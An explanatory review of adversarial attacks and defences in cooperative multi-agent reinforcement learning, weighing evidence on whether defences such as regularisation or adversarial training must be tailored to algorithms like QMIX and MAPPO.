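# Whether Defences Must Be Tailored to the Learning Algorithm in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

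## What do these systems learn, and what can a defence protect?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that picks actions in response to what it observes, and reinforcement learning adjusts the program so that its actions earn a higher numerical reward. In cooperative MARL, all the agents receive the same reward. This suits tasks such as controlling traffic signals, robot swarms or electricity networks, where one operator wants a good overall result from many separate controllers.

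A small change to what one member of such a team observes, or to a message it receives, can sometimes make the whole team fail. Researchers have proposed many defences, but they built and tested most of them on a single learning algorithm, the procedure that turns experience into behaviour. To judge whether such a defence also protects a team that learned with a different algorithm, we need to know something about what the different algorithms produce.

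### A team of five units

For example, *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) tests MARL on small battles from the computer game StarCraft II. On the map 2s3z, the learning team has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close quarters. Each of these five units has its own agent. The team faces an identical army controlled by the game's scripts.

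At every time step, each agent receives a list of numbers giving the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every unit within a radius of nine, together with the nearby terrain and the last actions of visible teammates. Anything farther away is left out, so an agent cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. The agent then moves in one of four directions, attacks one of the five enemies (if it is within a radius of six), or stops. A dead unit's only action is to do nothing. Once all five agents have acted, the team gets a single reward, which grows with the damage done and the enemies killed and includes a bonus for winning. A Zealot that draws fire while the Stalkers shoot receives the same reward as they do. Working out whose actions produced the reward, known as the credit assignment problem, is one of the main difficulties of training.

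An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it has observed into an action. In current systems, a neural network computes the policy. The network usually keeps some memory of earlier observations, because a single observation contains little information.

The formal name for a problem of this kind is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Samvelyan and colleagues write it as

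G = ⟨S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, γ⟩

Here S is the set of true states of the battle, U is the set of actions available to an agent, and P is the probability of moving from one state to another given all the agents' actions. The shared reward is r. Z is the set of possible observations, and O determines which observation each agent receives in a given state. There are n agents, and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal solution consists of n policies, each depending only on its own agent's history, that together maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards. Finding one is infeasible for problems of realistic size, so learning algorithms look for good policies instead. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024), the worst-case complexity is essentially doubly exponential, compared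 with polynomial for a single agent that observes the full state.

### Training together, acting apart

The simplest way to train the five units would be to let each learn alone, treating the other four as part of its surroundings. This works on some tasks, but the other four are learning too, so each unit's surroundings keep changing, and single-agent algorithms are not designed for that.

Most researchers therefore use centralised training with decentralised execution. Training takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm can use information that no single unit has. On SMAC this includes the position and health of every unit on the map. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. Amato notes that nobody has formally defined the approach, and applies the term to any training that uses information or coordination the agents will lack later.

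This division matters for security because someone who attacks a trained team can disrupt only what the agents still use, which differs between the two main families of algorithm.

### Value decomposition: a score for every action

In the value decomposition family, each agent's network outputs one number per action, an estimate of how useful that action is to the team. The agent takes the action with the highest number. During training, it sometimes tries random actions to discover better ones.

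However, the five agents receive one team reward, so training has to combine their numbers into one team value, Q_tot. The earliest deep-learning method of this type, VDN (value decomposition networks), adds them up. It then compares the sum with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and adjusts all the networks to reduce the difference.

QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe in full, replaces the sum with a mixing network. The mixer takes the values of the five chosen actions and the global state, and outputs Q_tot, under one condition:

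∂Q_tot / ∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a

Raising one agent's value Q_a can never lower the team's value Q_tot. The designers enforce this by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixer. So if each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the resulting joint action has the highest Q_tot. On 2s3z, with eleven listed actions per agent, this means the algorithm does not need to search through 161,051 joint actions.

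Because of this condition, QMIX can misjudge situations in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. QPLEX, a later member of the family, relaxes the condition and can in principle represent any team value for which the agents' individual best choices together make up the joint best choice.

After training, the mixer is no longer used. The five remaining networks (often copies of one network) each turn an agent's history into a list of scores.

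### Actor-critic: a policy and its temporary judge

Actor-critic algorithms train two kinds of network. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward the team can expect, and training uses this estimate to improve the actor. Because the critic is used only in training, it can take in the whole team's observations and actions, in which case it is called a centralised critic. Like the mixer, it is discarded at deployment.

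Actors differ between algorithms. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) introduced MADDPG, in which the actor outputs one definite action, normally a continuous quantity such as a force. The same observation always yields the same action, so the algorithm adds random noise during training to try alternatives. To improve the actor, it calculates how a slight change in the action would affect the critic's estimate, then moves the actor's output in the direction that raises the estimate. Execution uses only the actors. According to Amato, MADDPG is no longer widely used because newer methods often do better, but many other algorithms now use a centralised critic.

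MAPPO is the most widely used of the newer methods. Its actor outputs a probability for every action, and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities. For example, a Stalker in a given position might attack with probability 0.8 and step back with probability 0.2. Each update compares an action's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding the change once their ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, which keeps the policy from changing abruptly. Both families of methods solve the example well when nobody interferes. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu et al., 2021) reports a median win rate on 2s3z of 100% for MAPPO and 95.3% for QMIX.

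*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) sets out a family of algorithms that includes HAPPO, which also uses actors that assign probabilities to actions. HAPPO gives each agent its own network, whereas MAPPO often has similar agents share one, and it updates the agents one after another. A small game from the same paper shows why updating in turn can matter. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if they choose differently, earns nothing if both choose 0, and loses 1 if both choose 1. Suppose both currently choose 0 with probability above 0.6. If the other agent's policy stays fixed, each agent does best by switching to 1. If both switch at once, the team loses 1. If one switches first and the other then responds, the second stays at 0 and the team earns 2.

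### Where researchers test

SMAC is the most familiar testing ground for these algorithms. *SMACv2* (2022), the paper on a revised version, sorts SMAC's 14 maps into even battles such as 2s3z, battles in which the enemy has extra units, and maps that require one particular manoeuvre. The usual measure is the win rate. SMAC's actions are discrete, so MADDPG needs some adaptation to run on it. Amato calls SMAC nearly fully observable, so its results may not carry over to tasks where agents have to act on much less information.

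The particle environments, which Lowe and colleagues used for MADDPG, are simpler. Agents move around a two-dimensional plane with landmarks, and some can broadcast messages. In cooperative navigation, they must cover all the landmarks without colliding. In predator-prey, slow pursuers chase a faster target. In a third task, only the speaker knows the colour of the correct landmark, and it must guide a listener there because it cannot move itself. Researchers usually measure performance by reward or distance, since there is no battle to win or lose.

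Two other settings, traffic and power-grid simulations, are closer to practical use. In traffic simulations, an agent typically controls a single vehicle or the signals at a junction. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) covers both MADDPG and MAPPO. In power-grid simulations, agents regulate equipment on an electricity network and earn reward for keeping the network within safe limits. A disturbance may show up as longer queues in traffic or unstable voltage in a grid, so a ten per cent loss does not mean the same thing in each environment.

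### Where a disturbance can enter

Random faults and deliberate attacks can enter a system at the same points. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023) surveys attacks on trained agents, while *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also covers attacks on training. Together they list six entry points: observations, actions, messages, environment dynamics, rewards and training data.

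In the historical example of an attack on observations, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a five-unit QMIX team on 2s3z and then attacked only one of its Stalkers. With the teammates' policies fixed, they first used reinforcement learning to find which of the victim's actions would harm the team most over the whole battle. Then, at each time step, they altered the victim's observation until its own network gave the harmful action the highest score. They changed the numbers in the observation in pairs, starting with small steps and enlarging them when an attempt failed. This second step needs access to the internals of the victim's network, which makes it a white-box attack; a black-box attacker does not have that access.

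The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its average reward from 20 to 9.4. In replays, the Stalker left its team at the start, hid until the others were nearly dead, and then walked towards the enemy.

The alterations in these experiments were noticeable. They added up to 8.3 on average across 96 numbers, each on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about as much as moving four of them from one end of the scale to the other. When Lin and colleagues instead made the Stalker act at random, the team won only 3.4% of its games. The two sides are evenly matched, so a team with one useless unit will usually lose, and a good part of the damage comes from losing a teammate at all, however it happens. The experiments covered one learning algorithm, QMIX, on one map, with no defence in place. They show that a QMIX team can collapse when one member's inputs are altered, but not whether a MAPPO team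 would have held up better.

An attacker may also control an agent's actions directly. When Lin and colleagues let their adversarial policy control the Stalker, the team again won none of its games, with an average reward of 9.35. Altering the observations had therefore done almost as much harm as controlling the actions.

An attacker can target messages only where agents communicate, and SMAC units do not communicate explicitly after training. In the speaker and listener task, an attacker could change the colour named in a message in transit and send the listener to the wrong landmark. Standen and colleagues distinguish this attack from one in which a hostile agent sends false messages of its own.

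Environment dynamics are the rules by which the surroundings respond to the agents. Wu and colleagues describe a method by Bector and colleagues that gradually adjusts the environment during training until a whole group of learners adopts the behaviour the attacker wants, without access to any agent's internals. After training, an opponent can have a related effect by moving in ways that lead the team into situations it handles badly.

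Rewards matter mainly during training, because a deployed policy no longer learns from them. Rakhsha and colleagues, whose work the same survey summarises, describe an attacker who steers a learner towards a chosen policy by making small changes to the rewards. Corrupted training data can be harder to notice. In the MARNet attack, the attacker plants a trigger in the environment and tampers with the recorded actions and rewards. The team then performs normally until the trigger appears, when a few agents that observe it take their worst actions.

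### What the defences do

Adversarial training, one of a handful of proposed kinds of defence, trains the agents while an attacker disturbs them. Standen and colleagues warn that in deep reinforcement learning it tends to protect only against the attack used in training. Another kind, adversarial regularisation, adds a penalty during training when a small change in an agent's observation changes its output. That output is a list of scores in QMIX, a single action in MADDPG and a set of probabilities in MAPPO, and this difference could affect how well the same penalty works on each.

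Other defences change the learning rule, for instance by making the agents maximise their reward under the worst permitted disturbance rather than under no disturbance. Wu and colleagues write this goal as max_π min_δ J(π, δ), where π is the policy, δ is the disturbance and J is the expected return.

Message filtering discards or discounts suspicious messages before they influence an action. Detection monitors the running team for signs that something has gone wrong. For example, Lin and colleagues suggest that each agent could estimate its teammates' action values and use the estimates to identify a malicious teammate. Filters and detectors can sometimes leave the learning algorithm unchanged, whereas the other defences intervene in training.

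## Why might a defence depend on the learning algorithm, and what would show it?

A defence applied during training has to act on something the learning algorithm produces, and QMIX, MADDPG and MAPPO produce different kinds of output. They also explore differently and use different information while they learn. If an attack does its damage through the parts that differ, a defence that protects a QMIX team could leave a MAPPO team exposed, and anyone deploying a team would have to tailor the defence to the algorithm.

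Researchers seldom state in full the argument that a defence should depend on the learning algorithm. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) comes close. It argues that the "passive" defence common in robust reinforcement learning does not suit teams whose agents exchange messages, and proposes an "active" one, in which agents reduce the influence of messages that may be malicious. This is an explicit argument for fitting the defence to the system, but the choice depends on whether the agents communicate, not on how they learned. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) only implies the argument. In its tests, MAPPO withstood altered observations better than QMIX, although the agents' networks had the same structure, and the paper speculates that the critic or the mixer might be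 responsible. This speculation is a reason to look for algorithm-specific defences, but it is not evidence that they work better.

The survey by Standen and colleagues shows that many defences have been tested narrowly, but not that they fail to transfer between algorithms. In their 2023 preprint, they warn that researchers test many defences only against the attack each was designed to counter, which is a concern about attacks rather than algorithms. Of the 28 entries for defences in the survey's tables, 19 list a single defended algorithm. QMIX appears once, and MAPPO and MADDPG do not appear. The abstract of the journal version, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), mentions a way to compare attacks and a list of knowledge gaps, but makes no claim about matching defences to algorithms.

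### Four claims under one name

"Tailoring" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may leave the others untouched.

The mildest claim is that the loss, the quantity that training minimises, must be rewritten for each algorithm. A principle such as "a small change of observation should not change behaviour" may suit every algorithm but need a different formula for each. To confirm this, researchers would show that a formula written for one algorithm is undefined or useless on another, but works once rewritten.

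A related claim is that a defence's settings, such as the weight of a penalty or the size of the disturbance used in training, must be retuned for each algorithm. The claim holds if the best settings for one algorithm do clearly worse on another than settings tuned for it. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They ran more than 82,620 experiments with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drone swarms, traffic and power grids. In 9 of the 18 tasks, the settings influenced results more than the choice of algorithm did. Better settings alone raised robustness by 34.78% on average, and raised that of methods designed to be robust by 65.83%. But several changes, including early stopping and a higher learning rate for the critic, helped consistently, so some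 of the retuning may need to be done only once rather than for each algorithm.

A stronger claim is that different algorithms need different defences. For example, QMIX might need adversarial training while MAPPO might need regularisation, even after both methods have been adapted and tuned for both algorithms. If this is true, a practitioner cannot look up the best defence and adjust it to their algorithm.

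The last claim is that the defence must be built into the learning rule, for instance by redesigning the mixer or the critic. Such a defence has no separate part that anyone could move to another algorithm.

### The same push on two kinds of output

A small calculation shows why the type of output might matter. Consider an agent choosing between attacking and retreating. Close to a given observation, its network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the inputs. Each input j then affects the gap between the two actions' outputs through one number, w_j, the difference between its weights for the two actions. An attacker who may change every input by up to 0.05 does most harm by pushing each one in the direction that narrows the gap:

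largest change in the gap = 0.05 × Σ_j |w_j|

If the absolute weight differences add up to 8, the gap moves by 0.4.

A QMIX agent assigns a value to each action and always takes the one with the highest value. Suppose it values attacking 0.3 above retreating. If a perturbation leaves retreating 0.1 above attacking, the agent will retreat every time.

A MAPPO agent outputs logits, which are then converted into probabilities. With two actions, the preferred one has probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two logits. If the push reduces the gap from 2.0 to 1.6, the probability of attacking falls from 0.88 to 0.83. In 100 such decisions, this agent would retreat about 17 times instead of 12, while the QMIX agent would retreat 100 times instead of never.

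This does not prove that outputting probabilities makes a policy safer, because the contrast depends on the two starting gaps, which the example assumes. Training determines the scale of both gaps and weights. If the designer multiplied every reward by ten, the QMIX agent's gap would grow to 3 and its weight differences to 80, so the push would move the gap by 4 and the choice would still flip. Whether the choice can flip depends on the gap divided by the most the push can change it, which is 0.75 for the QMIX agent and 5 for the MAPPO agent.

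Swapping the gaps reverses the result. The push doesn't close a value gap of 2.0, so the QMIX agent still chooses the same action. But it changes a logit gap of 0.3 to −0.1, which lowers the MAPPO agent's probability of attacking from 0.57 to 0.48. If the deployed MAPPO agent takes its most probable action instead of sampling, it switches actions completely, as the QMIX agent did before the swap.

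The example does show that the two kinds of agent fail in different ways. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action keeps the same choice until a disturbance passes some threshold, then switches to a different action. If the agent instead samples its action from a probability distribution, almost any disturbance shifts the probabilities slightly. A defence for the first kind should therefore widen the gap between the best action's score and the others, while the second kind needs a defence that limits how much the probabilities change.

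### Exploration, critics and shared networks

The algorithms also explore differently. QMIX and MADDPG add randomness during training and remove it afterwards, whereas in MAPPO randomness is part of the policy and can persist after deployment.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proves that lasting randomness can help a single agent against an attacker. Its example has three states and two actions, and the attacker can make any state look like any other. Without the attacker, the best policy is worth 100 from every state. Under attack, the same policy is worth 0, because the attacker always shows the agent a state that calls for the wrong action. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability is worth 50 with or without the attacker. Under attack, no deterministic policy is worth at least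 50 from all three states. Always taking the first action, for instance, is worth 100 from two of them and 0 from the third.

The coin-tosser is safe because it ignores its observations, but it gives up half the achievable reward. Useful policies lie between that extreme and full reliance on observations. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, cite a proof that rewarding an agent for keeping its actions random makes it robust to a certain class of changes in the environment. They add that noisy exploration suits mild uncertainty better than targeted attacks do. The controls for exploration also differ between algorithms. Li and colleagues varied the size of the exploration noise in MADDPG, but in MAPPO and HAPPO they varied the weight of a bonus for random behaviour. Advice to "explore more" therefore has to be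 translated into the setting that each algorithm uses.

Critics and mixers also matter, even though they are used only during training. Some adversarial training uses the critic to construct the attack, by searching for a false observation that makes the agent choose an action with a low estimated value. This requires a critic that scores actions, written Q(s, a). DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends, has one, but PPO, the single-agent basis of MAPPO, normally learns only V(s), the value of being in a state. An attacker can search for a false observation with a low V instead, but an observation of a bad state doesn't necessarily make the agent choose a bad action, so the agent trains against a weak attack.

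Another possible reason is parameter sharing, in which all agents use copies of one network, so that one alteration might fool the whole team. Standen and colleagues suspect that teams with identical policies are more vulnerable, but note that nobody had tested this. Li and colleagues later found that sharing can reduce robustness. However, sharing is a setting that they could switch on or off in all three of the algorithms they tested. A difference in robustness between a MAPPO team that shares parameters and a HAPPO team that doesn't may therefore be due mostly to sharing rather than to the algorithms.

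Finally, algorithms differ in what agents exchange while learning. In some decentralised algorithms, neighbouring agents send each other estimates, so a hostile agent can corrupt what the others learn. A defence can screen those estimates for outliers. The same defence wouldn't help a QMIX team trained in one simulator, because its agents don't send each other estimates.

### One principle, three losses

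The clearest example of rewriting a loss comes from single-agent learning. Zhang and colleagues study an attacker who replaces the true state s with a false one, ŝ, chosen from a set B(s) of permitted alterations. The environment continues from the true state, and only the agent's view of it changes. They prove that for any policy π, the loss of value under the worst such attacker obeys

max_s [V(s) − V_attacked(s)] ≤ α · max_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

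D_TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The factor α depends on the discount factor γ and the largest reward, but not on the policy. If no permitted alteration changes the agent's behaviour much, no attacker of this kind can reduce its reward by much. This suggests training the agent with a penalty that keeps D_TV small.

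The inequality is a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, while two policies' values can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the action probabilities shift by less than about one percentage point. The inequality is useful for identifying what to penalise, which takes a different form in each algorithm.

PPO assigns probabilities to actions, so the distance is well defined. For continuous actions, the actor outputs a mean action μ(s), and a covariance matrix C describes the random spread around it. Zhang and colleagues replace D_TV with a related quantity that is easier to compute, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and obtain

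R_PPO = ½ Σ_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

The penalty grows with the square of the shift in the mean action relative to the spread of the policy's actions, so the penalty is small when the shift is much smaller than the spread.

DDPG outputs one definite action. Two different actions do not overlap at all, however close they are, so D_TV jumps to 1 at the slightest change and gives training no indication of how to improve. Zhang and colleagues get round this by imagining random noise of standard deviation σ added to the action. The distance then grows smoothly with the change in the action, and the penalty becomes

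R_DDPG = √(2/π) · (1/σ) · Σ_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} ‖μ(s) − μ(ŝ)‖

where μ(s) is the actor's single action and the π under the root is the number 3.14.

DQN, a single-agent algorithm that learns a value for every action much as a QMIX agent does, takes the action with the highest value Q. The distance is 0 if the best action a* stays the same and 1 if it changes, which again gives training nothing to follow. The penalty therefore acts on the lead of the best action:

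R_DQN = Σ_s max{ max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} max_{a ≠ a*} [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

With c = 1, a best action that still leads by 0.4 under the worst alteration contributes −0.4 to the penalty. Training can reduce the penalty further by widening that lead, but only until it reaches 1.

Applying the DDPG penalty to DQN's scores would be a mistake, because it would penalise any change in them, even one in which all the scores fall together and the choice of action stays the same.

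The penalty weights needed retuning too. Zhang and colleagues multiplied each penalty by a factor κ, which they tuned separately for each algorithm. They tried values from 0.003 to 1 for PPO, from 0.005 to 0.02 for DQN, and, for DDPG, from 0.1 to 3 on two simple tasks and from 30 to 1,000 on the others. The schedules also differed. DDPG trained without the penalty for the first half of its steps and DQN for the first quarter, while in PPO the permitted alteration grew gradually from the start.

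With these adjustments, the principle helped all three algorithms. Under the strongest attack tried, PPO's reward on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, rose from 884 to 6,074. DDPG's reward on the four-legged Ant rose from 142 to 2,007. In the video game Pong, DQN went from losing every point to winning every point. These results support rewriting and retuning the principle for each algorithm, and they count somewhat against the claim that each algorithm needs a different defence.

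Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the DQN formula to a team in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*. They apply it to each agent's own network, sum the results, and leave the mixer out of the penalty. They can treat each agent separately because QMIX requires that a higher individual value never lower the team value. However, the extension weakens the theory. When several agents choose independently, the distance between their joint behaviour before and after an attack can be as large as the sum of the individual distances, so five agents that each shift by one percentage point may together shift by almost five.

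### A weakness they all share

One argument against tailoring is that all these algorithms use neural networks. Schott and colleagues describe how small, deliberate changes to the input can mislead such networks whatever their task, and report that attacks invented for image classifiers work equally well on reinforcement learning agents. The simplest of these attacks, the fast gradient sign method, calculates how the output responds to each input and moves every input a small step in the harmful direction. It requires only a network and a way to measure harm, so an attacker can use it without knowing whether QMIX or MAPPO trained the network.

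If the weakness lies in the networks, defences that act on the networks should transfer between learning algorithms. Schott and colleagues give several examples. Reducing the capacity of a network's deeper layers can make it more robust. A network with memory suffers less from a single false observation because it also draws on earlier ones. Another kind of network has a mathematical limit on how fast its output can change with its input. A designer could use any of these in a value network or an actor.

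A defence may still depend on the learning algorithm when the agents' networks share a design. In the worked example, both agents were equally sensitive to their inputs, but their behaviour changed by very different amounts because the algorithms turn outputs into actions differently. Training can also give networks of the same design different sensitivities. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* suggests this may have happened with QMIX and MAPPO.

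Some of the damage may come from losing a teammate rather than from the network or the algorithm, as with the randomly acting Stalker of Lin and colleagues. The other four units would have to provide the protection against that. So the disagreement is about where most of the damage arises. One defence may work for every algorithm if the damage arises between observation and output, but tailoring has more to offer if it arises in how the algorithm trains the network or uses its output.

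### When does a difference call for a different defence?

Showing that algorithms need different defences requires evidence of how much each defence helps each algorithm. Researchers have attacked several algorithms and found that some lose more performance than others, but algorithms that differ in vulnerability may still need the same defence.

Suppose a researcher attacks teams trained with two algorithms, A and B, first undefended and then with each of two defences, D and E. The win rates under attack in this invented example are:

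| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10% | 60% |
| Defence D | 50% | 65% |
| Defence E | 30% | 90% |

The first row shows only that A is more vulnerable. The other rows show an interaction, meaning that the benefit of a defence depends on the algorithm. D adds 40 points to A and 5 to B, while E adds 20 to A and 30 to B. The ranking also reverses, with D better for A and E better for B. The algorithm should determine the choice of defence in this case, because using E for both teams would lower A's score by 20 points and using D for both would lower B's by 25, compared with giving each team its better defence.

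Now suppose the results were these:

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10% | 60% |
| Defence D | 50% | 90% |
| Defence E | 30% | 65% |

The difference in vulnerability is the same as before, and the benefits still vary. But D works better than the other defence on both algorithms, so anyone choosing between the two doesn't need to know how the team learned.

An interaction without a reversal is also hard to interpret, because which algorithm the defence helps more can depend on how the gain is measured. In the second table, D adds more points to A than to B (40 against 30), but it prevents a larger share of B's defeats (75% against 44%), since B had only 40 points left to gain. The reversal in the first table does not have this problem, because E beats D on B by either measure.

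The results of Zhang and colleagues allow a real comparison of this kind, though for single agents. They tested PPO and DDPG on two of the same simulated robots, with the same limits on the attacker. The numbers are rewards under the strongest of the attacks they tried. Adversarial training here means the simple version, with attacks on half of the training steps:

| | Hopper, PPO | Hopper, DDPG | Walker2d, PPO | Walker2d, DDPG |
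|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 734 | 606 | 914 | 790 |
| Adversarial training | 42 | 41 | −12 | 837 |
| Regularisation | 1,403 | 1,609 | 2,468 | 1,210 |

Regularisation comes first in every column. The interaction on Walker2d is large, because adversarial training ruined PPO and left DDPG about where it was, but regularisation would still be the better choice for both algorithms. The comparison covers only two algorithms and one rather crude alternative defence, so it cannot rule out reversals elsewhere, but the results match the pattern of the second invented table.

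### Controls against a false reversal

Unequal tuning can produce an apparent reversal. If a researcher tries six settings of D on algorithm A and only the default on B, D will look better suited to A, even if the six settings are equally good. If repeated training runs of the same system vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the best of six runs will be about 19 points above the average by luck alone, which is nearly all of D's 20-point lead over E in the first table. Each combination of defence and algorithm should get the same number of trials, and the reported result should come from fresh runs.

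The undefended team needs tuning as well. On Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary PPO earned a reward of only about 2,000 with the published settings and about 5,000 with new learning rates. Their defended agent scored about 6,600 without any attack, so the defence would have appeared to add about 4,600 if they had compared it with the poorly tuned version, rather than about 1,600.

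The attack must also be strong against every system in the table. An undefended PPO agent on Walker2d earned 4,620 without interference and 4,589 under the attack that uses the critic, but only 914 when Zhang and colleagues trained a separate critic for the attacker, one that scores actions. On Ant, the ordinary critic attack cut DDPG's reward from 1,487 to 187. An attack with the same name can therefore be strong against one algorithm and weak against another, which produces a false difference between them. The remedy is to try several attacks, adapt each one to the defended system, and count the worst result. This matters especially for detectors and filters because, as Standen and colleagues point out, researchers have already built attacks on image classifiers that evade detection.

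Where possible, a comparison between algorithms should keep everything else the same, including network size, memory, parameter sharing and the rule for choosing actions after training. The last of these matters because a MAPPO team that samples actions from its policy may respond to a defence differently from one that always takes the most probable action.

Finally, a researcher has to train each combination several times from different random starting points, known as seeds. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per task for PPO and 11 for DDPG, because results varied so much between runs. With the standard deviation of 15 points assumed above and one run per combination, the measured difference between two defences has a standard deviation of about 21 points. That is more than D's lead on algorithm A, so the order of D and E could easily be due to chance. With ten runs each,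 the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 7 points. Showing a reversal requires this precision on both algorithms, because the researcher has to establish both that D is better on A and that E is better on B.

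## Are some learning algorithms easier to disrupt than others?

In 2022, *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* compared how well QMIX and MAPPO teams withstand attacks. The paper introduced MARLSafe, a set of three tests that interfere with a team's observations, rewards and actions. Because the agents' networks had the same structure, any difference between the teams should come from how they learned.

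The tests used two StarCraft maps, 2s3z and 11m. The 11m map is a battle between two teams of eleven Marines, which are ranged infantry. Each win rate in the table comes from 32 games against the hardest scripted opponent.

| | QMIX, 2s3z | MAPPO, 2s3z | QMIX, 11m | MAPPO, 11m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Altered observations | 9.38% | 65.62% | 0% | 31.25% |
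| Corrupted rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One hostile agent | 0% | 0% | 6.25% | 0% |

Only the altered observations produced a large difference between the algorithms. The attacker used the fast gradient sign method, moving every number in an observation by 0.05 in the direction that lowered the network's output for the agent's preferred action. On 2s3z, QMIX won 3 of its 32 games and MAPPO won 21. The MAPPO team killed 4.25 of the five enemies on average, and the QMIX team killed 1.69. The paper's text states that both algorithms' win rates fell below 15%, but MAPPO's was 66% in the paper's results.

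The reward test instead corrupts training by flipping the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each episode. The largest rewards come from damaging and killing enemies, so agents trained with either algorithm learned to run away, and games often ended at the time limit. An algorithm that learns well from false rewards will produce a bad team, so these zeros are not evidence of a weakness specific to QMIX or MAPPO.

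In the action test, one agent becomes a traitor. Its teammates keep their trained policies, while the traitor learns by trial and error to make the team lose, using only its own observations. The test reveals little on 2s3z, because an evenly matched team with one useless unit usually loses anyway. It reveals more on 11m. On the standard map that 11m is based on, ten trained Marines beat eleven almost every time, so losing one Marine doesn't necessarily decide the battle. The paper concludes that the traitor's behaviour also disrupts its teammates' decisions. However, those ten Marines had trained as a team of ten, whereas the traitor's teammates had trained in a team of eleven.

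QMIX won two games against the traitor on 11m and MAPPO won none, which the paper presents as a sign that QMIX is more robust to this attack. But if we assigned two wins at random among the 64 games, both would go to QMIX about a quarter of the time. A milder attack that left both teams winning some of their games would be a better test.

### Does the gap come from the algorithms?

The gap between QMIX and MAPPO under altered observations on 2s3z is too large to come from luck in individual games. Over 32 games each, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate is about 3% to 24% for QMIX and about 48% to 80% for MAPPO.

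Luck in training is harder to rule out. The paper does not report how many teams were trained with each algorithm, so each figure may describe a single team. Playing more games with that team would measure its win rate more precisely, but would not show how well another team would do if trained with the same algorithm from a different seed. If the win rates of such teams again have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the difference between two teams has a standard deviation of about 21 points. The gap of 56 points on 2s3z is 2.7 times that, which would still be hard to attribute to chance, but the gap of 31 points on 11m is only 1.5 times that. If the standard deviation between teams were actually 30 points, the gap on either map alone would not be convincing.

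The attack also used only one size of disturbance, a step of 0.05, although a QMIX agent switches actions only when a disturbance passes some threshold. When Lin and colleagues attacked a QMIX team, the search for a misleading observation sometimes failed because the harmful action's value was too far from that of the agent's original choice. A step of 0.05 may be just large enough to change many of QMIX's decisions but slightly too small to change many of MAPPO's. Because QMIX's values and MAPPO's logits can have different scales, the same step may not test both equally severely. Testing several sizes would show whether MAPPO holds up better at every size or merely fails at a slightly larger one.

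The attack also lowers the output for the preferred action without accounting for the other actions, whose outputs may fall too. For example, an alteration that makes a Stalker appear close to death can lower the value of every action without changing which one is best. An attack that narrowed the gap between the preferred action and the others would probably do more damage to both teams, so MAPPO's 65.62% is not a lower limit on its performance.

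MARLSafe suggests that QMIX's mixing network and MAPPO's critic may cause the gap. The gap could also arise because the two algorithms explore differently, or because QMIX learns from stored experience while MAPPO uses recent experience. A direct test would train the same agent network with QMIX and with VDN, which has no mixing network. It would also train MAPPO with a critic that sees the whole team and with one that sees only a single agent's observations. If the mixing network were responsible, QMIX and VDN teams should respond differently to the same attack. MARLSafe includes no such comparison, so the cause of the gap remains unknown.

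### Thirteen disturbances and no overall winner

Li and colleagues removed some of these uncertainties in their NeurIPS 2025 study of MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. They trained every configuration from five seeds and tested each team under 13 disturbances. Their total of 82,620 experiments (5 seeds × 18 tasks × 34 configurations × 27 evaluations) counts each trained team 27 times: once without a disturbance, then once during and once after each of the 13 disturbances.

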